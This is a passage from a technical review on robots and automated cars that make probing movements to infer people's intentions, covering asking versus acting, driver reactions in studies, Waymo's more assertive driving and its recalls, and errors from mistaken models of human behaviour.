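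Probing movements can also cause problems. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark of ten tasks that require finding things out by handling objects, robots were much worse at exploring than at manipulation. They also disturbed the scene and rarely restored it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that a robot should consider whether it can undo an action, since a doubtful but reversible one may be worth trying without asking.

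People's answers can be unhelpful too, and *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes this in the calculation. After a failure, the robot can act on its own diagnosis, which is right with probability p, or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. The published costs fit a price of 1 for the right repair, 11 for the wrong one and 3 for a question:

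cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) = 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if p is below 0.59. If a question costs 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. The same comparison applies to checking a sensor. If a check made the diagnosis 90% accurate, acting afterwards would cost 2. A robot that is right 40% of the time should then prefer the sensor to a question if the check costs less than 3.4.

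A person may also be slow to reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a software agent that can search for an answer or send a question to a busy human. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Once it has asked, it should keep searching while the human is unavailable until five searches have failed. A robot could also keep looking after sending its question.

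### Speech against movement

| Channel | What it can reveal | If the person does not respond | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken question | Goals, preferences, reasons | The robot learns little | Noise, speech impairment, a busy person |
| Pointing or highlighting | Which object the person wants | The robot learns little | The person is not looking |
| Probing movement | What the person will do next | The robot may treat this as an answer | Different types react alike |
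| Looking again | Physical facts | It does not matter | Only the person has the information |
| Waiting | Whatever the person would do anyway | The interaction may stall | The person thinks the robot has understood |

Speech can carry the most information. A cook who names one of 30 equally likely recipes gives the robot 4.9 bits, while a driver's yes-or-no reaction to a nudge gives at most 1. But movement can be better when few possibilities remain. In the salad-and-stew example, fetching the salt, which the cook needed anyway, gained 0.8 bits, while asking "salad or stew?" would have gained 0.71 if the robot misheard 5% of the answers.

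Speech is also too slow for some settings. Requests in Whitney and colleagues' study took 5.9 seconds on average with the easy layout and 9.3 with the hard one, while a merge in Wang and colleagues' simulations took about six seconds. A driver in another car probably couldn't hear the question. Ghose and colleagues add that a disability can prevent someone from explaining their goal in words, and that a question can interrupt another conversation or task.

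A spoken answer is useful only if the person is willing to answer truthfully. Whitney and colleagues' model assumes cooperation, and Rosen and colleagues' model treats people's replies as 99.9% reliable once they have understood the question. A driver who wants to keep the robot car out has no reason to cooperate. Slowing down is harder to fake, since a driver who slows has given up some room, but the driver might have slowed for a junction rather than for the robot car.

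People can decline a question more easily than a probe. In Whitney and colleagues' model, silence is equally likely whichever object the person wants, so it leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The merging car has no neutral outcome, so when the driver holds speed, its belief in "yielding" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even if the driver never noticed the nudge. A planner could reduce this error by including "did not notice" among the hidden states.

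No published experiment seems to have compared asking with probing for the same hidden state. *Visual Proactivity* comes closest. Its robot used movement to show where it wanted to meet a person for a handover, and people who first headed for the two outer places shifted towards places closer to the robot without a spoken prompt. In 30% of cases, the robot went to the place it predicted the person would choose, and in 16% it slowed down and asked them to choose between that place and the one that suited the task best. The robot used speech as a fallback, so the study did not test speech against movement, and the movement changed people's goals as well as responding to them.

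Ghose and colleagues compared only planners that did not speak, but their kitchen would suit a direct comparison of questions and probing movements. One robot could ask for the recipe at the start, another could fetch shared ingredients and watch, and a third could wait. Researchers could then compare wasted steps, total time and the effort each robot required from the cook.

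## How people react to robots and automated vehicles that test them

In their 2016 paper on probing, Sadigh and colleagues wrote that further work was needed to establish how far people accept different kinds of probes. Ten years later, hardly anyone has done that work. There seems to be no published experiment in which people were exposed to movements a robot chose in order to learn about them, and were then asked whether they minded.

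This gap makes it hard to judge whether a probe is worthwhile. In the merging example, the car's nudge was worth 0.6 seconds and delayed it by 0.5 seconds, a net gain of 0.1 seconds. The car should not nudge if its designers count the other driver's discomfort as equivalent to more than 0.1 seconds of delay, but they have no measurements from which to set that value.

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, reviewed how researchers test planners that predict other drivers' responses. Many researchers use simulated drivers, which can't give opinions. Those who test with real people usually aim to show that the planner can run in real time. Two lane-changing studies reported only single trials, and another tested 20 people in a simulator but described only a few of their encounters in detail. In one of the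 fullest studies, 24 people met an automated car at intersections. The researchers asked them about safety and comfort and recorded their brain activity, but each person met the car only three times.

Studies of how people behave around automated vehicles have a different weakness, which is that the cars mostly followed a fixed script. Researchers have placed drivers opposite such cars at intersections, on rural roads and in narrow passages. A scripted car can creep forward, but it can't back off when the driver looks distracted, so the people in these studies never experienced a complete probe. Barry Brown and others instead studied public videos of drivers reacting to a real automated car. Scarì and colleagues value the realism of this work but point out that it examines individual incidents, so it can't show how common a reaction is.

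### Merging with an automated car

Scarì and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test. Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. In some trials they merged onto a one-lane highway, and in others they were already on it when another car merged. The other participant drove that car in half the trials, and an adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' planner drove it in the rest. Each person completed 40 trials after 10 practice trials.

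Scarì and colleagues told the participants that they would meet only each other. The automated cars were green and grey and the participants' cars were yellow and blue, so people could describe the cars separately afterwards without knowing which were automated. The researchers changed the planner's vehicle model and retuned its reward weights, but they don't report whether the planner included a reward for information. The results therefore apply to a car that plans around a driver's reactions and may or may not have been probing the driver.

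People spent significantly more time looking at the other car when it was automated, in both lanes. Scarì and colleagues treat this as a sign of extra mental work. The automated car's presence also significantly affected who went first (p = 0.024), but only when the participant was merging.

Participants collided with the automated car 11 times and with each other 3 times. The published rates are 3% and 1%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The 1% rate counts each encounter between two participants twice, once for each participant. If the three crashes were separate events, participants crashed in 3 of 200 encounters with each other (1.5%) and 11 of 400 with the automated car (2.75%), which is a smaller difference. With so few crashes, the study couldn't show whether the automated car was more dangerous.

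People's reports were less favourable. They used buttons on the steering wheel to say how safe they felt throughout each trial. When the merging car crossed the line, they felt safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was automated. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. One called the green and grey cars "aggressive, reckless" and the yellow one normal. Another said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

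Participants complained about both aggression and indecision. A probe could easily draw the same two complaints, because it is a movement the car hasn't committed to. The merging car moves toward the other lane, and if the driver there holds speed, it moves back. An onlooker who doesn't know that the car is updating its beliefs about the driver sees it push in and then back out. Legible motion can't fully solve this, because a car that is still finding out whether it can merge has no settled intention to show.

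Of the 13 people who noticed a difference, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the automated car, seven became more cautious, and one changed only slightly. The car would have trouble telling a driver who hangs back because the car looks reckless from one who is happy to make room.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology who already knew about automated vehicles, and their average age was 25.7. Some of their complaints, such as those about abrupt speed changes, may reflect this planner's tuning rather than assertive merging in general. Local custom probably matters too, since Scarì and colleagues note that drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto highways, which is less common elsewhere. They also quote an earlier finding that discomfort comes from breaking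 a social rule, not from coming too close. A safety margin in metres would not account for this discomfort.

### Wrong guesses and interruptions

There is better evidence about robots that misread a person's goal. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people play an online game in which a human figure and a robot had to visit all the tasks on a map as quickly as possible. Either could complete some of the tasks alone, while others needed both of them at once. The researchers analysed 196 participants, who each played 45 rounds, 15 with each of three robots:

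- A fixed robot followed its original plan unless that plan stopped working.
- A reactive robot made a new plan each time the person finished a task.
- A predictive robot changed its plan while the person was still moving.

For half the participants, the predictive robot was told the person's goal as soon as they chose it. For the others, it inferred the goal from their movement, using the noisily rational model. The researchers made the human figure swerve to one side before heading to its target, so that the robot would sometimes infer the wrong goal. Its inferred goal was wrong about 27% of the time, ranging from 15% to 41% across maps.

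| Robot | Compared with | Finished sooner by (seconds) | Rated higher by (points on a 7-point scale) | Went for the same task as the person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | – | – | – | 18.1 |
| Reactive | Fixed | 0.52 | 0.72 | 14.6 |
| Predictive, had to guess | Reactive | 0.47 | 0.91 | 8.6 |
| Predictive, knew the goal | Reactive | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.5 |

The ratings average people's answers about the robot's ability, contribution, fluency, perceptiveness and trustworthiness. All the differences in time and ratings were significant. In a direct comparison of the two groups, wrong guesses added 0.34 seconds to a round and lowered the rating by 0.36 points. Whether their predictive robot had been guessing made no significant difference to how participants ranked the three robots at the end. People clearly preferred a robot that tried to anticipate them, even when it was wrong a quarter of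 the time, to one that waited.

Wrong guesses did little harm in this game, however. The robot set off in the wrong direction and corrected itself as the person moved on. It completed slightly more of the single-person tasks than the robot that knew the goal, perhaps because a wrong guess sent it to a different task that needed doing anyway. By contrast, the users of assistive arms who complained about wrong predictions had a robot pushing against their own commands, and a kitchen robot that tips the onions into the wrong pan can't fix the mistake by turning round. The robot in the game also never acted in order to learn, so the result shows that people tolerate mistaken inferences, but not whether they tolerate tests. Liu and colleagues add that people prefer the robot to take the lead and give instructions when a schedule is fixed in advance, as in some factories.

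Robots that ask questions or offer help also interrupt people. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compares a robot that engages people continuously with one that takes a more balanced approach. Its 32 volunteers, aged 19 to 65, rated statements about whether the robot interrupted unnecessarily, invaded their personal space, intervened at bad moments and respected their autonomy. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) adds a short personality test to the same four statements, on the idea that what one person finds attentive may feel intrusive to another.

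Researchers could put these four statements, almost unchanged, to drivers and cooks after a probe, but they would need to add at least one about whether the person felt that the robot was testing them. The robot in *When Should Robots Intervene?* had a red button on its screen that let people cut off its speech, whereas a driver has no similar way to stop a nudge.

### Robotaxis that became more assertive

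The public's largest exposure to assertive automated driving has come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars were once known for being too polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car would wait for the other to go.

By mid-2025 that was changing. SFist's *Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a Human* (2025) described cars in San Francisco that began to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars, saw them anticipating more and driving more assertively in general. In December, electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reported that the cars hesitated for less time, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly.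 Bindley described one that avoided waiting its turn at a multilane four-way stop by setting off with the car beside it.

Waymo confirmed the change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same, even though this is normally against the rules.

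David Margines, another product director at Waymo, said the company had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but had found none, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because other people expect them to be assertive. Waymo also said its data showed the change had made the cars safer, though SFist noted that it had not seen the data.

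Participants in Scarì and colleagues' simulator study called the automated car both aggressive and hard to predict, which suggests that assertiveness alone doesn't make a car predictable. This is compatible with Waymo's argument if people find a car that commits to a move easier to predict than one that starts and stops. If so, the argument supports decisive driving but gives little support to probing.

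Waymo explains its cars' movements as ways to get through traffic and doesn't suggest that they are meant to learn about people. A car that rolls forward behind a pedestrian who has nearly crossed gains no information it needs. But the pedestrian can't tell why the car started moving sooner than expected, so reactions to these cars give some indication of how people would react to real probes.

People inside and outside the cars reacted differently. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, told Bindley that Waymos had become agile enough for her to take them to parts of San Francisco where she had avoided them, although some of the gaps they left alarmed her. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. This caught him off guard, and he preferred the cars' old driving style. Cossette Drossler, who lives in the city, didn't want to be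 stuck behind a car that made a complete stop on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust it to judge when it was safe not to.

These three people in a newspaper article can't show how common each view is, but they do suggest that surveying only passengers would be misleading. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports a field study at a real crosswalk that includes both pedestrians and passengers, two groups that it says researchers had always studied separately.

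### Complaints, crashes and regulators

Pedestrians have complained about how Waymo's cars infer intent. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crosswalk. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, as well as the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might also not stop if the cars beside it didn't.

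In his video, Fowler took one step off the kerb and stopped to see whether the car would yield, in effect probing it. But stopping removed the forward motion that the car relied on as evidence that he meant to cross, so each was waiting for the other to show its intention. Fowler objects that the car shouldn't have been estimating his intention at all, because California law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Predicting his intention more accurately would not address that objection.

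Many other complaints about robotaxis have little to do with assertive driving. A Los Angeles Times column, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), mentions cars that honk at one another when they return for the night, and noise from charging lots in Santa Monica that led Waymo and the city to sue each other. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Of these problems, only the close calls are relevant to how near a car can safely come to someone to see what they will do.

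The crash record gives some support to Ludwick's worry about passive cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious, such as by stopping in a freeway lane. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the crashes, but more assertive driving would have prevented few of these. The Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a light in 24 of the 48, and it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, presumably correctly, in only 6.

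These rear-end crashes suggest a risk in braking slightly to test the driver behind, as Sadigh and colleagues' simulated car did. Waymo's reports show that drivers often fail to react to a car that has slowed or stopped in front of them, and distracted drivers, whom the probe is meant to detect, are the most likely to fail. The reports don't show that braking of this sort causes crashes.

Crash statistics also leave out most of what people object to. Waymo estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Schreiber's encounter would not count toward that figure because nothing hit him.

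In these reports, regulators responded to particular failures and traffic violations, not to assertiveness. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. California officers couldn't ticket a driverless car then, although Bindley reported that the law was about to change.

The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that bus cameras in Austin had caught Waymos passing stopped school buses at least 22 times in the school year, with children visible in seven cases. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix the software, and the US road-safety regulator announced the recall on 11 December 2025. Eight days later, the cameras caught another Waymo passing a stopped bus. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update.

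In one of these cases, the car did ask for help. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The car had been right to stop, but the assistant wrongly answered no, which was worse than not answering, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

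California regulators also barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* links the ban to a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. The ban and the recall that followed concerned closed lanes and police directing traffic, so they don't show how a regulator would view a car that nudges drivers to test them.

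### Whether explaining the movement helps

People might react differently to a robot's nudge if they knew it was a test. No experiment seems to have compared people who were told a robot was testing them with people who were not, so this has not been measured.

Researchers have mostly hidden the purpose of the behaviour from participants. Scarì and colleagues did so to stop opinions about automation from influencing people's judgements, which makes their participants' complaints better evidence of a reaction to the driving itself. Volunteers in *Visual Proactivity* knew that they would meet a robot with different ways of navigating, but not that it would sometimes head for another meeting place to change their minds.

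To measure how people's beliefs about a movement affect their reactions, an experimenter has to keep the movement the same and change only the beliefs. *In the driver's mind* (2024) did this with thirty drivers in a simulator, who decided whether to overtake when facing oncoming cars they believed were either automated or driven by a person. For the "human" cars, an experimenter sat beside the participant and pretended to drive with disconnected equipment. Some of the oncoming cars slowed briefly to signal that there was room to overtake. The study measured whether drivers took the gap and how quickly they decided. The same design would work for studying a probing movement if one of the labels told drivers that the car was checking whether they would let it in, and the experimenter asked them afterward about annoyance.

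*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) showed 206 participants computer-generated scenes from behind an automated car's dashboard, with either a lot or a little information about the situation, and asked them to rate their comfort and their trust in the car. This design tests what an occupant wants to know, but the person a nudge affects most is in another vehicle and can't see the dashboard.

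Some users of Gopinath and Argall's robot arm undid the mode switches they had asked for, apparently without seeing what the switches were for. This is the best hint that an explanation might help. Those users wanted the arm to infer their intent, so an explanation would have helped both them and the arm.

Explaining the nudge to a driver could weaken it as a test, because a driver who knows that the car is only checking, and will go back if nobody makes room, has less reason to slow down. Suppose the explanation lowers a yielding driver's chance of slowing from 0.8 to 0.5, and a non-yielding driver's from 0.2 to 0.1 (these numbers are also invented). The nudge would then give the car about 0.15 bits of information instead of 0.278. The car would have to nudge more often to learn as much, which might annoy people more than unexplained nudges would.

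## Wrong conclusions from a mistaken model of the person

The merging car can misread a driver who reacts honestly and knows nothing about the test. Suppose that in the car's model, non-yielding drivers slow with probability 0.2 when the car edges towards them, but in reality this startles them and they slow with probability 0.6. Yielding drivers slow with probability 0.8, as in the model.

When a driver slows, the car still calculates a belief of 0.8 in "yielding". The correct figure is

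(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 4/7, or about 0.57

Merging saves 4 seconds if the driver yields and loses 10 otherwise. When the driver slows, the car expects merging to gain 1.2 seconds on average, but it actually loses 2. Since drivers now slow 70% of the time, nudging and acting on the reaction loses an average of 1.4 seconds per encounter, before counting the half-second that the nudge takes. A car that couldn't probe would have waited and neither gained nor lost time. The information therefore has negative value here, which can't happen with a correct model.

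### Why a probe can mislead faster than watching

The size of a Bayesian update depends on how much the predicted behavior of the two types differs. In the car's model, slowing after a nudge multiplies the odds of "yielding" by 4, while slowing on an undisturbed road multiplies them by 1.5. The correct factor after a nudge is 1.33, so the car treats weak evidence as strong.

More nudges make this worse. A startled non-yielding driver slows about six times in ten, and each time the driver holds speed, the car divides the odds of "yielding" by 4. After ten nudges, it puts the probability of "yielding" at 0.94. If the car had only watched, and the driver had held speed ten times in a row, that probability would have fallen slightly, in the right direction, to 0.39.

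With repeated evidence, a robot's belief moves towards whichever hypothesis best predicts the person's reactions, even if none of the hypotheses is right. A driver who slows 60% of the time looks more like the type expected to slow 80% of the time than the type expected to slow 20% of the time. If startled drivers slowed only 40% of the time, many nudges would lead the car to the right answer, though a single nudge could still cause a bad merge.

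The planner adds to the problem because it chooses the movement that the model predicts will separate the types most. It therefore tends to pick movements for which the model exaggerates the difference.

### Where the error comes from

The startled driver is an example of the car using a wrong reward function. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, a driver with a 0.2 chance of slowing loses 1.4 units of reward by slowing, and a driver with a 0.6 chance gains 0.4. The car considers the right two types of driver but is wrong about what one of them prefers after a nudge.

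Models of ordinary driving have errors too. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested several on vehicle paths recorded by drones above German highways. They trained each model only on situations very similar to the test cases and gave it the lane each car would end up in. Even so, a Gaussian model was reasonable only for deviations that happen at least 1% of the time, and the models often misjudged the probability of rarer ones by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better on the rarer deviations. Cheng and colleagues argue that the noisily rational model fails in the same way, because in their setting it reduces to a Gaussian. That reduction depends on the shape of the reward function, so the argument doesn't apply to every version of the model.

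These errors matter more for safety margins than for interpreting a common reaction such as slowing. A car that left its predicted safe region once in every 1,000 ten-second stretches would do so about every three hours, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that the rate for human drivers is below one in ten million. A nudge may also put drivers in situations that the recordings hardly cover, which Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out of their test.

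A robot can also misread a person when its list of possible intentions leaves out the real one. The car's list has no entry for a driver who slows to take the next exit, so it counts the slowing as evidence of yielding. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot wrongly infers that she wants it closer to the table.

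Differences in place and culture can give a car the wrong starting belief about drivers or lead it to misread their reactions. Suppose that only 20% of local drivers are the yielding type, but the car starts with a 0.5 belief that any given driver is. After the driver slows once, the car's belief rises to 0.8 when it should be 0.5, so the car merges and loses 3 seconds on average. Further nudges correct this error, because the car still interprets each reaction properly. But where custom makes nearly everyone slow for a merging car, slowing no longer identifies the yielding type, and more nudges don't help. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested on the same country's highways, so their results can't show how well a driver model works in other countries.

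Two hidden causes can produce the same behaviour. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of an automated car following a human driver who slows down. The driver may want the car to slow too, or may be inviting it to pass. Seeing the same slowing again won't show which one the driver means, so the car needs a different observation, such as whether the driver also moves aside.

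The noisily rational model has a built-in version of this problem. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so someone with strong preferences and erratic behaviour looks the same as someone with mild preferences who acts on them consistently. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by fixing the overall size of the reward weights, which makes values of β comparable.

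### A confidence parameter

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of the robot's confidence in its model of the person, instead of the person's rationality. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β. The belief shifts towards high values when the person does what the model predicts, and towards low values when the person does something that looks pointless under the model. Lower values spread out the predictions, so the robot leaves more room. The robot gradually discounts old evidence, so it can regain confidence.

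Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. In one setting, the walkers went round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. A robot that adjusted its confidence in its model of the walkers kept further from them than robots with a fixed high or low confidence, and arrived sooner. When the walkers headed for a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the adjusting robot kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adjusting the confidence did no harm. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation.

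The method helps the merging car much less. In a simplified version, β is either 1, where the car trusts its model, or 0, where it expects drivers to react at random. The car starts with 50% confidence in the model and nudges the driver once or twice.

| Driver's reactions | Probability if the model is right | Probability if reactions are random | Confidence in the model afterwards | Belief in "yielding" under the model | Correct belief |
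|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Slows twice | 0.34 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Slows, then holds speed | 0.16 | 0.25 | 39% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The car can't tell from one nudge whether its model is right. If the driver slows a second time, the car becomes more confident in the model just as its belief about the driver becomes badly wrong. The parameter detects people who behave inconsistently or in a way that no hypothesis predicts, so it misses a startled driver, who does exactly what the model predicts a yielding driver would do.

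The coffee spill was easier to detect because each sideways step was unlikely under the model. The car could get similar evidence by predicting a driver's whole reaction, since a startled driver may brake sharply and then speed up again, while a yielding driver keeps slowing.

When the car's confidence in its model falls, it also stops probing. At β = 0.5, the model expects yielding drivers to slow 67% of the time and non-yielding drivers 33%, so the nudge's expected information gain drops from 0.278 bits to about 0.08. Not probing avoids some false conclusions, but the car also collects less of the evidence that could correct its model. Fisac and colleagues did not face this problem because they assumed that people do not react to the robot.

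### A "none of these" option

Language-instructed robots can include "an option not listed here" among their choices, and a robot that infers intent from movement can do something similar. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 method estimates whether a push on the arm concerns anything the robot knows about, using

β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. In a simplified case with two directions, a push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives a β̂ of 25, so the person probably wanted the arm lower. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives 0.11 because most of the effort did nothing to lower the arm, so the robot mostly ignores the push.

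Twelve people each corrected one aspect of a moving arm's behaviour, such as its distance from the table. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of those aspects. β̂ was significantly higher for corrections to aspects the robot knew about (p = 0.0017). They also report that the method reduced unintended learning in a user study with a physical arm.

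Bobu and colleagues' 2020 version applies the idea to whole demonstrations. If the most likely β is low for every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. One simulated demonstration kept a cup away from a person's body. The robot couldn't represent that goal, and its belief spread almost evenly over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β.

For the merging car, suppose the designer adds an "other" type with a starting probability of 10%, a driver who slows 60% of the time but never makes room. After the driver slows once, the car's belief in "yielding" is 0.71 and it narrowly decides to wait, which is correct. If the "other" type had started at 5%, the car would have merged. Even at 10%, if the driver slows again, the belief rises to 0.84 and the car merges, losing about 1 second on average. The protection depends on the starting probability the designer gave the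 "other" type, and a few misleading reactions can overcome it.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a wrong model of the person for slight noise in the person's input. This can happen when the person wants something outside the robot's list of hypotheses but their input still fits one of them fairly well. The researchers expect the mistake to become more common as the list gets richer, because a larger set of hypotheses can explain almost any input. They propose collecting much more input from the person, until no single hypothesis fits all of it.

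### Learning how one person reacts

Losey and O'Malley have the robot learn a person's way of communicating along with their goal. If θ is what the person wants and φ is how they show it, the robot updates both together:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · P(a | x, θ, φ)

In one example, a robot sorts screws into short and long after a person points to one short screw. The choice reveals roughly where the boundary is if the person deliberately picked the longest of the short screws, but much less if they picked any short screw. A robot that considered both kinds of teacher possible, and learned which kind it had, made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one kind. It still did better over time even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each kind was.

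In a larger simulation, the robot inferred preferences from demonstrations, and learning the person's style led to better behaviour even when some of the demonstrated actions were random. But the robot couldn't tell some styles apart, because teachers with those styles gave nearly identical demonstrations. Every user was simulated and kept the same style throughout.

The merging car could also learn whether a driver is easily startled. Suppose it assumes that, when nudged, half of non-yielding drivers slow 60% of the time and the other half 20%. After the driver slows once, the car's belief that the driver is yielding is 0.67, and it correctly waits. After the driver slows twice, the belief is 0.76, and the car wrongly merges. If the driver slows on six of ten nudges, the belief is 0.41, compared with 0.94 under the original model. The method therefore helps most when the robot has time to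 observe the same person repeatedly. A kitchen robot may work with the same cook every day, but a merging car meets most drivers once, for a few seconds. The method also works only if its designers anticipated startled drivers.

### Testing on people the model did not produce

A simulation can hide all of these errors if the simulated people come from the same kind of model that the planner uses, as they did in the tests by Hu and Fisac. If the merging car's designers tested it on drivers generated from its own model, they would measure a 0.6-second benefit from each nudge, even if each nudge lost 1.4 seconds with real drivers.

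Recordings of real people can test passive prediction but not probing, because a recorded driver can't react to a nudge from the robot. Fisac and colleagues could replay recorded walks because their method assumes that people ignore the robot.

Language models might serve as simulated drivers that react and don't come from the planner's own model. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, in a simple merging task that pairs of people had already done in a simulator. Two cars approach a merge point where neither has right of way, and each driver controls only acceleration. In each simulated encounter, two copies of the same model drove the cars. Once a second, each copy received a text description of the situation and replied with a plan.

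| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a collision (%) | 2.8 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Average gap at the merge point (metres) | 3.85 | 9.28 | 3.84 |
| Encounters in which both drivers changed speed substantially (%) | 53.0 | 94.5 | 42.7 |
| Effect of a speed advantage on going first | Strongly negative | Not significant | Positive |

Like people, both models were more likely to go first when they were on course to arrive first. Gemini also had almost exactly the same average gap as people but collided nine times as often, so a simulated driver can have a realistic average gap and still be a poor test of safety.

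The last row matters most for probing. For a given projected lead at the merge point, the faster human driver was less likely to go first, probably because that car was still further back. Neither language model reproduced this. Several of the planners described earlier probe by accelerating, so they depend on how the other driver responds to speed. But the experiment varied the cars' starting speeds and didn't test reactions to a deliberate probe.

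Small changes to the instructions also altered the results. When the researchers stopped showing o3 its previous plan, it began to respond to speed as people did. The same change didn't do this for Gemini and made it less human-like in other ways. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models are not yet validated substitutes for human drivers. Newer models may do better, but each would need its own comparison with people.

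Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 study with eight drivers is still the clearest human test of any driving planner discussed so far. Its planner succeeded with hand-set weights, which suggests a rough model can be enough when the two states produce very different reactions. Scarì and colleagues mostly measured how participants behaved and felt, so their study gives little evidence of whether the car's inferences about people were correct.

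A developer could look for the startled-driver error in records of many encounters. The car's model predicts that 50% of drivers will slow after a first nudge, but in the example 70% do. After 100 encounters, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The excess could mean that startled drivers are slowing, or that five-sixths of drivers are the yielding type, in which case merging after a driver slows would gain 3.3 seconds on average. To tell these apart, the developer has to check how many of the drivers who slowed then made room. About 57% would do so if drivers were startled, and about 95% if most drivers were the yielding type.

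## People who adapt to probing or exploit it

The startled driver reacted honestly, and the car misread the reaction. In every calculation so far, the nudge has also left the driver unchanged, as Sadigh and colleagues assume. But a nudge may change real drivers. They may also learn over many meetings how the car responds, and some will use that knowledge to mislead it.

### When the nudge changes the driver

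Suppose a nudge annoys one in five yielding drivers (an invented figure) so much that they stop making room, even if they slowed at first. When a driver slows, the car raises its estimated probability that the driver will yield to 0.8. The correct probability is 0.64, because a fifth of the yielding drivers will no longer make room. The car therefore calculates that merging will gain 1.2 seconds on average, when it actually loses about 1 second on average.

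To account for this, the belief update needs another factor:

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ T(θ′ | θ, u) · P(a | x, u, θ) · b(θ)

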